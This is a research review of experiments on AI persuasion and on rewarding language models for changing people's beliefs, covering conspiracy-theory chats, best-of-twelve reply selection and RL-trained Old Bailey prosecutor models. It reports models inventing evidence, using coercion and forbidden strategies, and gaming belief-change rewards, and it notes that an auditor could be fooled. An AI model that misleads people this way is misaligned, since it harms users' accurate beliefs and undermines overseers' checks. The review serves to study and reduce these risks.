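The table leaves out GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, because it mostly didn't follow its instructions. In 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

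Moving people equally far toward and away from the truth can make them less accurate on average. A typical participant in the first experiment starts out 55% confident in a false theory. If the AI lowers her confidence by the average amount, to 43%, her Brier score improves by 0.12. If it raises her confidence to 69%, her score worsens by 0.17. A reward based on unsigned belief change would be higher for the harmful conversation (0.14) than for the helpful one (0.12).

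The design also resembles the coin-flip test for raters. Participants moved by an average of about 0.13 towards a randomly chosen side. This would add at least 0.13², or about 0.017, to their expected squared error compared with an ideal reader who knew the side was chosen at random. Participants didn't know this, so part of the shift may have been reasonable trust in an AI that sounded like an expert.

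Participants' ratings of the AI wouldn't have exposed the problem. In the first experiment, they rated arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said they learned more new information from them (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14). Costello and colleagues suggest that arguments for a conspiracy theory may seem more informative because people don't expect them. Participants also found the AI that argued for the theories more collaborative, perhaps because they had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the AI that argued against the theories was challenging their judgement. The second experiment had similar results. However, in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, participants gave better ratings to the AI that argued against the theories.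 The preference for the misleading AI may therefore not hold for every model.

### How large truth's advantage is

The usual reason for expecting truth to win arguments is that true claims have more and better evidence. But an AI can make up evidence for false claims. When Gemini 3 Pro promoted conspiracy theories, 89% of its checkable supporting claims were false. A test of whether the truth is easier to argue for should therefore prevent the AI from making up evidence.

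Costello and colleagues' third experiment came close to this. They gave standard GPT-4o the same task but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against the theories, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for them.

Much of this 6.4-point advantage arose because the AI sometimes argued against theories it was supposed to promote. It failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because the accurate facts it had started to present led it to argue the opposite. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. Among conversations where GPT-4o would have followed either instruction, the advantage was about 3 points, with a confidence interval from just above 0 to about 6. This is the cleanest estimate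 of how much more persuasive honest arguments are when their conclusion is true, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of a single model.

The advantage is small because an AI can mislead people with accurate statements. It can select suspicious facts, leave out the context and put true claims side by side to suggest a false conclusion. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. Checking each sentence of an answer for accuracy would miss most of this.

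Arguments for the accurate side produced large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while 7% of those who heard arguments for it raised theirs by at least that much. These people alone add at least 0.16 × 0.4² ≈ 0.026 to the average squared change for the accurate side and 0.07 × 0.4² ≈ 0.011 for the inaccurate one. This is a reason to prefer squared change to unsigned change, which gives large moves less weight. But part of the difference may be because participants had more room to fall than to rise. They started at 55 on average, and someone who starts above 60 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

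The effect of corrections is more encouraging. Everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory then read a warning that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below its starting level. The fourth experiment also gave the follow-up conversation to people whom the AI had argued out of a theory. Their belief stayed down, which suggests that the follow-up reversed only the shifts away from the truth.

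The conditions favored the correction. GPT-4o had the transcript and the misleading AI's instructions, its task was to rebut falsehoods, and participants had just read that they had probably been deceived. Most raters would get none of this help, and debate experiments are a better test of what an ordinary opponent can do. Liu and colleagues didn't test corrections.

The difference was much larger in what people were prepared to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people who would post in favor of them by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theories from Claude, Gemini and Grok raised it by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Perhaps people are more careful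 when their reputation is at stake. A developer could try asking raters what they would tell a colleague, but this might make little difference for facts such as the age of a bridge, which are less embarrassing to get wrong than conspiracy theories.

### When raters are already right

A reward for changing minds has another bias, which would exist even if arguments for true and false claims were equally strong. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans each rate 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). GPT-3 then labeled each statement true or false, and about half of the participants also saw a short explanation. All participants could then revise their ratings. About half of GPT-3's labels were wrong.

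Danry and colleagues measured persuasion as the size of the change in belief, regardless of direction. Deceptive explanations of headlines changed belief more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points when the headline was true and 0.29 when it was false, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. A wrong label by itself lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Adding a deceptive explanation lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32. Explanations that didn't logically support the label were less effective at making false headlines believable. The study didn't test whether a correction would undo these effects.

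Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may change beliefs more because they are more novel or emotional. The limits of the rating scale could be a simpler reason. If a reader correctly rates a true headline 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, an honest explanation can raise her rating by at most 1 point, but a deceptive one can lower it by 3. When most people are already roughly right, contradicting them can change their ratings more than agreeing with them can.

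The quiz results give a rough idea of where the balance lies. Let a be the share of raters who already have the right answer, t the share of wrong answers that a truthful argument corrects, and f the share of right answers that a deceptive argument spoils. A truthful argument then changes (1 − a)t of all the answers and a deceptive one changes af, so truth earns more only if

a < t / (t + f)

With Claude's 41% and 22%, the threshold is about 66%, so the AI earns more reward by misleading raters when more than that share already know the answer. This assumes that t and f would be the same for harder questions, an assumption that favors truthful arguments. For example, if only guessers change their answers, truthful and deceptive arguments earn the same reward however hard the question is. Truthful arguments would earn more only on questions so misleading that people do worse than guessing.

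A belief-change reward is therefore safest on questions that most raters get wrong, but a developer needs an answer key to identify those questions.

### More claims, accurate or not

Persuasion would more often bring people nearer the truth if they could recognise bad evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they mostly can't, at least during a conversation. Its experiments covered 18,978 conversations and compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In most of the conversations, the persuader tried to raise someone's agreement, measured from 0 to 100, with a British policy proposal.

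Ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and elite debaters raised it by 8.3 points more. AI did 4.6 points better than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. This also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

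Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. An earlier study of 76,977 people had also linked persuasion to the number of claims. People's sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

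These are correlations, and slowing the AI down changed its speed and length as well as its number of claims. But they suggest that an AI rewarded for changing beliefs could easily learn to make as many factual claims as possible, with little regard for whether they are true.

On r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, replies that used logic and evidence won slightly fewer deltas. Hackenburg and colleagues' result probably deserves more weight, because they assigned people to persuaders at random and measured the change instead of relying on people to announce it. The setting may also explain part of the difference. A paid participant in a private chat can change their mind without losing face, which is harder for someone who has posted an opinion in public.

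Most of the change didn't last. When 2,782 people rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. A reward recorded straight after reading therefore mostly reinforces change that will fade. Policies have no right answer, so these results don't show whether accurate beliefs last longer than inaccurate ones.

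### Open argument and quiet hints

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged a conversation about the claim. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use instead. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After a month of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

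Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift was indistinguishable from zero.

The main obstacle was that few conversations offered a chance to mention basic income. It came up in only about 3.4% of them, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even those who did see the arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks about basic income were short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect of some remarks also had weeks to fade, whereas participants in the open conversation gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

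Knowing that the AI was trying to persuade them didn't help people resist it either. Participants in the open conversation rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher as an attempt to persuade them than others rated a chat about autumn, but it still moved people ten times as far as the covert remarks did. Participants in the covert group noticed only a little more bias than usual, but were less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

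A rater in a belief-change scheme states her credence in a claim and then reads an answer about that claim, which is much closer to an open conversation about it than to a passing remark. Her measured change will therefore overstate how much the same AI would shift opinions through passing remarks. It's a better guide to what happens when a user asks the AI directly whether something is true, which is where an AI trained to be convincing rather than accurate would do the most harm.

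## Selecting answers by how far they move people

In most of these experiments, researchers told an AI to be persuasive and measured the result. A belief-change scheme also uses the results to choose later answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They trained a reward model on thousands of recorded changes of opinion and used it to pick a chatbot's replies. They also checked the chatbot's factual claims, so they could see how accuracy changed as persuasion increased.

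### Three experiments on political opinions

Adults in the UK signed up through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, between December 2024 and May 2025. The three experiments had 42,357 individual participants, or 76,977 counting those who joined more than one experiment each time they took part. Each time, they read one of 707 political statements, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences.

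Most of them then talked to one of 19 language models, which were told to persuade them of the statement without revealing that aim. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, and participants then answered the same three questions again. The control group mostly chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' final opinions, in points on the 0–100 scale. This is directional change, because the researchers chose the side in advance.

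Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't calculate an accuracy gain for opinions on policies, so they measured the accuracy of the AI's statements. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims, and a version with web search scored each one from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, which is a lenient standard. On a sample of 198 messages, the automatic scores correlated at 0.84 with the average scores of two professional fact-checkers.

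### Sending the best of twelve replies

The reward model worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with the participants' opinions.
2. They cut each conversation into partial ones, containing the first turn, the first two turns and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. To stop it from memorising its examples, they also had it predict other things, such as the participant's next message and how much they would enjoy the conversation.
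4. In the later experiments, a chatbot drafted 12 replies to each message from a participant (20 in the third experiment). The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The main prediction is about the person's opinion at the end of the conversation, so a reply gets no credit for swinging that opinion back and forth before then.

If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the gain from picking one reply this way is roughly

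expected gain = e × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' real persuasiveness, and r is the correlation between that and the reward model's scores. The factor e is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of several random draws is expected to lie. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100, so going from 12 drafts to 100 would raise the gain by only about half. If the drafts are all equally persuasive, or the reward model's scores are uncorrelated with their persuasiveness, extra drafts don't raise the gain.

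### What selection gained and what it cost

Selection worked best on two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It added 2.32 points, nearly a third, to an average effect of 7.3. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points.

| Model | Effect with ordinary replies | Effect with the highest-scoring replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 9.0 |
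| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third. With selection, the small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Gains on the frontier models were smaller. There was no gain for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 taken together in the second experiment, and the average gain in the third was 0.80 points. Combining the two gives a gain of 0.63 points on top of an effect of 9.8, with no clear change in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent drafts, so the reward model has less variation to select from (a small s in the formula). They also think their method understates how much selection can increase persuasion,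 because all the drafts for a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy.

The researchers also trained the Llama models further to imitate 9,270 of the most successful dialogues from the first experiment. This increased persuasion by 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. The accuracy gain may have little to do with persuasion, because most of the dialogues came from GPT-4o, whose claims were more accurate than Llama's, and the researchers had excluded the weakest models.

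The lack of a persuasion gain is probably due to noise in individual conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues chose dialogues in which the participant moved further than their starting opinion and background would predict, but many of those participants may just have been easy to persuade that day. The reward model learned from all 56,283 conversations, including the failures, so it could average out more of this noise. A developer with a log of answers that changed people's minds should therefore be wary of training only on those answers.

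For frontier models, the developer's own training mattered more than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's training methods aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which change caused these differences.

### How much the number of claims explains

Each model also had one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told it to be as persuasive as possible, and others suggested a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or listening before arguing. The most effective prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts to listen first and to appeal to moral values did worse than the basic prompt.

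Prompts that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training. In their 2026 study of elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues list some possible reasons. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't separate these explanations. The last would be the worst for a belief-change reward, because many weak claims would get as much reward as a few good ones.

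But the number of claims explains little of the reward model's effect on persuasion. On the Llama models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. Selection must also have favored something else, perhaps claims that suited the person or better phrasing. It also raised participants' agreement that they had "learned a lot" by 3.3 points out of 100. Based on the relationship between that rating and persuasion across prompts, this increase would correspond to about 1.3 points of the gain, though people may say they learned a lot because an argument persuaded them.

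An experiment on conspiracy theories also suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version but only 3.8 when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Another version asked for replies that were as short as possible, which halved their length and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7. If each claim added 0.30 points here too, the effect should have shrunk by about 2.6 points, but belief fell by 13.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference from the standard version runs from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger, which excludes the predicted loss. Relevant evidence clearly mattered, but the chatbot could leave out a third of its claims without a detectable loss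 in persuasion.

### More facts, and more of them wrong

The prompt to supply facts made the frontier models less accurate. Each cell below gives two results from the third experiment, first the average for the other seven prompts and then the result for the facts prompt.

| Model | Checkable claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
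| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of how many accurate and inaccurate claims a participant read. With the March version of GPT-4o, the facts prompt raised the number of accurate claims per conversation from about 7 to 17, and the number of inaccurate ones from about 2 to more than 10.

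Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of choosing the model, prompt, training and use of personal information solely to persuade. They used a statistical model to predict the most persuasive combinations and tested the predictions on separate data. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

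Newer models may produce even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion prompt with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier experiments, but the comparison wasn't controlled.

### Whether the errors do the persuading

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the models had become more persuasive by making things up. They told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its effect on opinion fell by a statistically insignificant 0.73 points.

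This is weak evidence, because the instruction hardly changed the model's behavior. Conversations under the facts prompt typically contained about nine claims, so 2.5 percentage points is about one extra false claim in every four conversations. The test shows little about a model that makes things up freely, as Gemini 3 Pro did while successfully promoting conspiracy theories.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all the conditions, controlling for the total number of claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with less persuasion in all four sets of conversations, significantly so in two. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each extra inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more.

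This comparison is between models as well as claims, so it may not show that readers see through false claims. Grok-3 was the least accurate model in the third experiment and one of the least persuasive, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and it alone could account for much of this pattern. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Inaccurate claims had no such association in the study that included Grok-3, and in neither study were they more strongly associated with persuasion than accurate ones.

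Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence that the errors were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. One plausible explanation is that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

This is fairly good news for developers. If false claims are a by-product, a developer can throw out drafts that contain them before the reward model picks a winner, and lose little persuasion. If false claims were what changed people's minds, removing them would lower the reward, and an AI in training would learn to write falsehoods that the fact-checker misses. The Llama results also suggest that false claims are a by-product. Imitation and selection together moved people by 9.1 points with the small model and 9.9 with the large one, as far as selection alone did. If the two methods' effects on accuracy simply add up, the combined method's share of inaccurate claims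 was also about 2.7 percentage points lower than ordinary Llama's.

However, the errors will persist without such a check, because the reward doesn't penalize them. The accuracy figures also leave out answers that mislead by selecting true facts.

### After a month

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first experiment a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, depending on the set of conversations. For comparison, some participants had read a single 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking to it.

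| Format | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Single message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The conversation was clearly better immediately after reading, but its lead of nearly 3 points had almost disappeared a month later. A developer who used an immediate reward to choose between the two formats would have based the choice on a difference that mostly didn't last. The reward model's choices could have the same problem, but nobody knows how much of its 2.32-point gain would have lasted, because the follow-up took place before the researchers had used the model.

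### How far the results carry over

The participants were paid volunteers from one country, and they gave opinions on policies rather than judging how likely factual claims were to be true. Weighting the sample to match the UK census made little difference to the results on model size, but it can't show how people would respond to claims with a right answer. Someone rating a policy has to weigh pros and cons, and there is nearly always another consideration to bring up. One good source might settle a factual question, such as when a bridge opened, so a reward for moving people might not favor long lists of claims as strongly there.

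The reward model also only chose among replies that the chatbot would have written anyway. If a manipulative reply turns up once in 10,000 attempts, it will almost never be among 12 drafts, however highly the reward model would score it. Reinforcement learning on belief change can make such rare replies common, because it changes the chatbot itself.

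## Training a model on belief change

Reinforcement learning needs a new rating for every attempt the model makes. In the main experiment below, each training run used at least 1,600 conversations, with three statements of belief per conversation. Few developers could afford to pay people to do this, so a language model usually plays the rater. For example, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) probes a simulated rater's belief on every turn and uses the result as a reward. This trains a more persuasive model than giving a single reward at the end. A designer also needs to know what such a model does to become persuasive, and the best evidence comes from a mock courtroom.

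### A prosecutor with a numbered list of evidence

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained small language models to act as prosecutors in real trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The trial transcripts, split into separate pieces of evidence, come from a dataset created for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

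The prosecutor sees the charge and all the evidence, including anything that helps the defendant. It writes an argument of about 500 words to a simulated juror, who replies and states a probability of guilt. After three rounds, the prosecutor earns

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only encourages the model to lay out its reasoning and argument correctly. The rest of the reward is directional change, and the assigned side is always conviction. Wei and colleagues used two jurors, a neutral one who starts at 0.5 and a sceptical one who starts at 0.1 and is told to update reluctantly. Each juror starts every game with the same belief, so subtracting that starting belief doesn't affect which argument scores best. In effect, the prosecutor is rewarded for how sure the juror ends up that the defendant is guilty, whether or not he is.

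The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models from Alibaba with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 cases and kept another 100 for testing. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each case several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

The numbered list makes this experiment useful because the auditor only has to compare the prosecutor's claims with a short list. A fact-checker of an open-ended argument about immigration would have to compare each claim with everything known about the subject. The auditor, another language model, counts a claim as fabricated if it adds a specific fact, such as a named person, object, document, date or number, that appears in neither the list nor the description of the charge. It doesn't count unjustified conclusions or distortions of real evidence, though it records the distortions separately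 as misrepresentation. It is instructed not to count a claim when in doubt.

The auditor also checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Four of these, including misrepresentation and "false information" (their label for fabrication), distort the facts. The other seven are coercive, including "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to believe without giving a reason.

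The audit's 11 misaligned strategies don't include leaving out evidence that favors the defendant. The prosecutor even has instructions to reveal evidence strategically. An argument that uses none of the 11 can therefore still mislead the juror, so the audit gives only a lower limit on how misleading the models became.

### More persuasion, and six inventions per game

Training increased the reward. Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted the sceptical juror's belief by 0.49 on average and Qwen3-8B shifted it by 0.37. After training, both models averaged 0.86. The highest possible shift is 0.9, since this juror starts at 0.1.

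That means the juror ended at 0.96 on average, so it finished below 0.5 in at most 8% of games. The test cases contained the same evidence before and after training, so the extra certainty must have come from how the prosecutor selected, presented or added to that evidence.

Before training, the models fabricated about one claim per game against the sceptical juror. After 100 training steps, they fabricated more than six. Nearly all of Qwen3-4B's games against this juror then contained false information, compared with 73% for the version trained against the neutral juror. In this setup, making the juror harder to convince did not work as a safeguard, because it gave the prosecutor more reason to invent things.

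In one case from before 1914, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor. The trained Qwen3-4B told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence. It claimed that the bag was in a room only Gutteridge could enter, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside. It also used belief coercion, telling the juror, "The evidence now strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%".

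After training, both models also made up substantially more claims in two tasks they hadn't trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. A developer who rewards belief change on one kind of question should therefore look for fabrication on other kinds too.

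### What the reward had in common with the lies

Wei and colleagues then asked which strategies the reward favors. They collected 8,800 games in which the models argued under various instructions, some of which told them to use only one of the 42 strategies. They compared games with and without each strategy after removing the average differences between cases, models and sets of instructions, so a strategy couldn't look effective just because the model used it in easy cases.

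Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief, but logical appeal and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) also had positive associations. The reward didn't distinguish a good argument from an invented witness, so it didn't favor dishonesty in itself. But the models had limited real evidence and 1,500 words to fill over three rounds, and inventing something may have been easier than finding a new inference. These associations are correlations, and an especially forceful argument might contain both more fabrication and more of whatever else moved the juror.

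The trained models' false claims may not all have been lies, because the models may not always have recognized them as false. To test this, Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models, also at three stages, whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Sometimes the models got the question on its own, with the evidence provided. At other times, the judge asked it directly in the middle of the trial, and the models were required to answer truthfully.

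Models from later in training produced fabrications that were easier to spot, but they were worse at spotting any given fabrication. They also made more mistakes during the trial than outside it. So some of the fabrication was probably confusion rather than deliberate deception, and training on the reward made the confusion worse. A developer who wants to ask a model about its own claims would do better to ask a copy saved before training, in a separate conversation.

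### Instructions, examples and penalties

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what not to do. Wei and colleagues gave it definitions of all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also tried training the model first on 614 games in which the auditor found no misaligned strategies. These games came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model.

Both remedies helped at first, but much of the benefit disappeared once training on belief change began. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini kept some of their advantage. In some games, the model's written reasoning correctly identified the forbidden strategies, but the model used them anyway. One would expect this if the reward favored strategies that the instructions forbade, since only the reward changes the model during training.

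Wei and colleagues kept the instructions and also subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. The table shows the results with the sceptical juror, first for Qwen3-4B and then for Qwen3-8B.

| Approach | When measured | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-change reward alone | After 100 steps | Up by more than 25% for both | +76%, +132% |
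| Instructions | Before reinforcement learning | −6%, −14% | – |
| Instructions and the model's own clean games | Before reinforcement learning | −19%, −27% | – |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before reinforcement learning | −45%, −16% | – |
| Instructions and penalty | After 200 steps | −57%, −55% | +27%, +26% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty | After 200 steps | −72%, −61% | +31%, +49% |

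The last row is the best result, and Wei and colleagues judge its balance of persuasiveness and good behavior comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The penalty made the model much less persuasive, but some of that loss is welcome. If an invented confession moved the juror from 0.6 to 0.9, a developer who wants accurate raters loses nothing by giving up those 0.3 points. The harmful loss is any honest argument that the model never learned because it became too cautious, and the developer can't tell from the belief shift alone how large that loss is.

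The size of the penalty also matters. An untrained Qwen3-4B already moves the sceptical juror by 0.49, which leaves only about 0.41 to gain. That could offset the penalty for one misaligned strategy but not for two. The penalty applies once per strategy, so a second fabrication in the same game adds nothing to it. A model might therefore give up most of its misaligned strategies but keep the most effective one and use it freely. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. Penalising each fabricated claim would fix this, and the auditor already counts them.

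The penalty's effect is also somewhat uncertain because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, judged misaligned strategies during training and did the final audit. A prosecutor that learned to hide fabrications from this auditor would look like one that had stopped fabricating. As a check, PhD students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which corrects for chance agreement). This supports the audit, especially because the sample included models trained with the penalty. But the students were not blind to the auditor's verdicts, and the sample contained no games from models trained on belief change alone, where fabrication was most common.

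### Why learning to spot fabrication didn't help

If some fabrication comes from confusion, a model that can recognise its fabrications might stop making them. Wei and colleagues tested this by adding a second training task, in which the model was given a conversation and a claim and had to classify the claim as true or false. Real evidence was typically about 33 words long and fabricated claims under 10, so the model could have told them apart by length alone. The researchers therefore included real evidence with one detail changed, and real evidence that had been reworded.

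The models became almost perfect at recognising fabrication but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without making the models significantly better at recognising fabrication.

This is probably because the second task rewarded correct verdicts on claims, while the main reward still went to whatever changed the juror's reported belief. Nothing in training connected the two. Training gives a model an incentive to omit a claim it can identify as false only if omitting it increases the reward. A developer could still use this ability to reject drafts, but the ability alone did not change the incentive.

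### A juror who believes everything

Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear sign that fabrication made AI more persuasive to people, although their models fabricated only slightly more when told to. In the courtroom, fabrication was associated with larger belief shifts and increased rapidly during training. Several features of the courtroom probably explain the difference.

The most important detail is in the juror's instructions, which warn that the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence but add that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." The juror also never sees the list. A perfectly rational juror who accepted these instructions would have to believe the handwritten note existed, and would be right to raise the probability of guilt. The experiment therefore shows what training does when a rater trusts the AI's evidence and can't check it, not that the juror was foolish.

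People arguing about public policy may remember a statistic, distrust a source or notice that a claim sounds wrong. Almost nobody has such background knowledge about the theft of a sailor's bag more than a century ago. The courtroom is therefore a poor model of a conversation about taxes, but a better model of many questions people ask an AI because they don't know the answer.

Wei and colleagues also used more optimization. They trained their model on the reward for 100 steps, which can make a tactic common even if it raises the reward only slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues only told a model to fabricate or picked the best of a few drafts.

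Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off between persuasion and misaligned strategies when another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the sceptical juror. They didn't train against a juror that had access to the evidence list or had been told that some of the evidence might be invented. Such a juror would probably make fabrication less rewarding, though belief coercion and selective omission might then replace it.

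### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on an audience's choices instead of its beliefs and found much smaller increases in dishonesty. In each task, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for a product, a campaign message for an election candidate or a social media post about a news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, then said which version they preferred and why. In the training method shown below, the model learned to imitate the more popular version and to predict the audience's comments.

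| Problem in the messages | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

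The paper's most striking number, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The same training made Llama's posts more accurate, but nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Some of the errors were small and easy to miss. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article gave at least 78.

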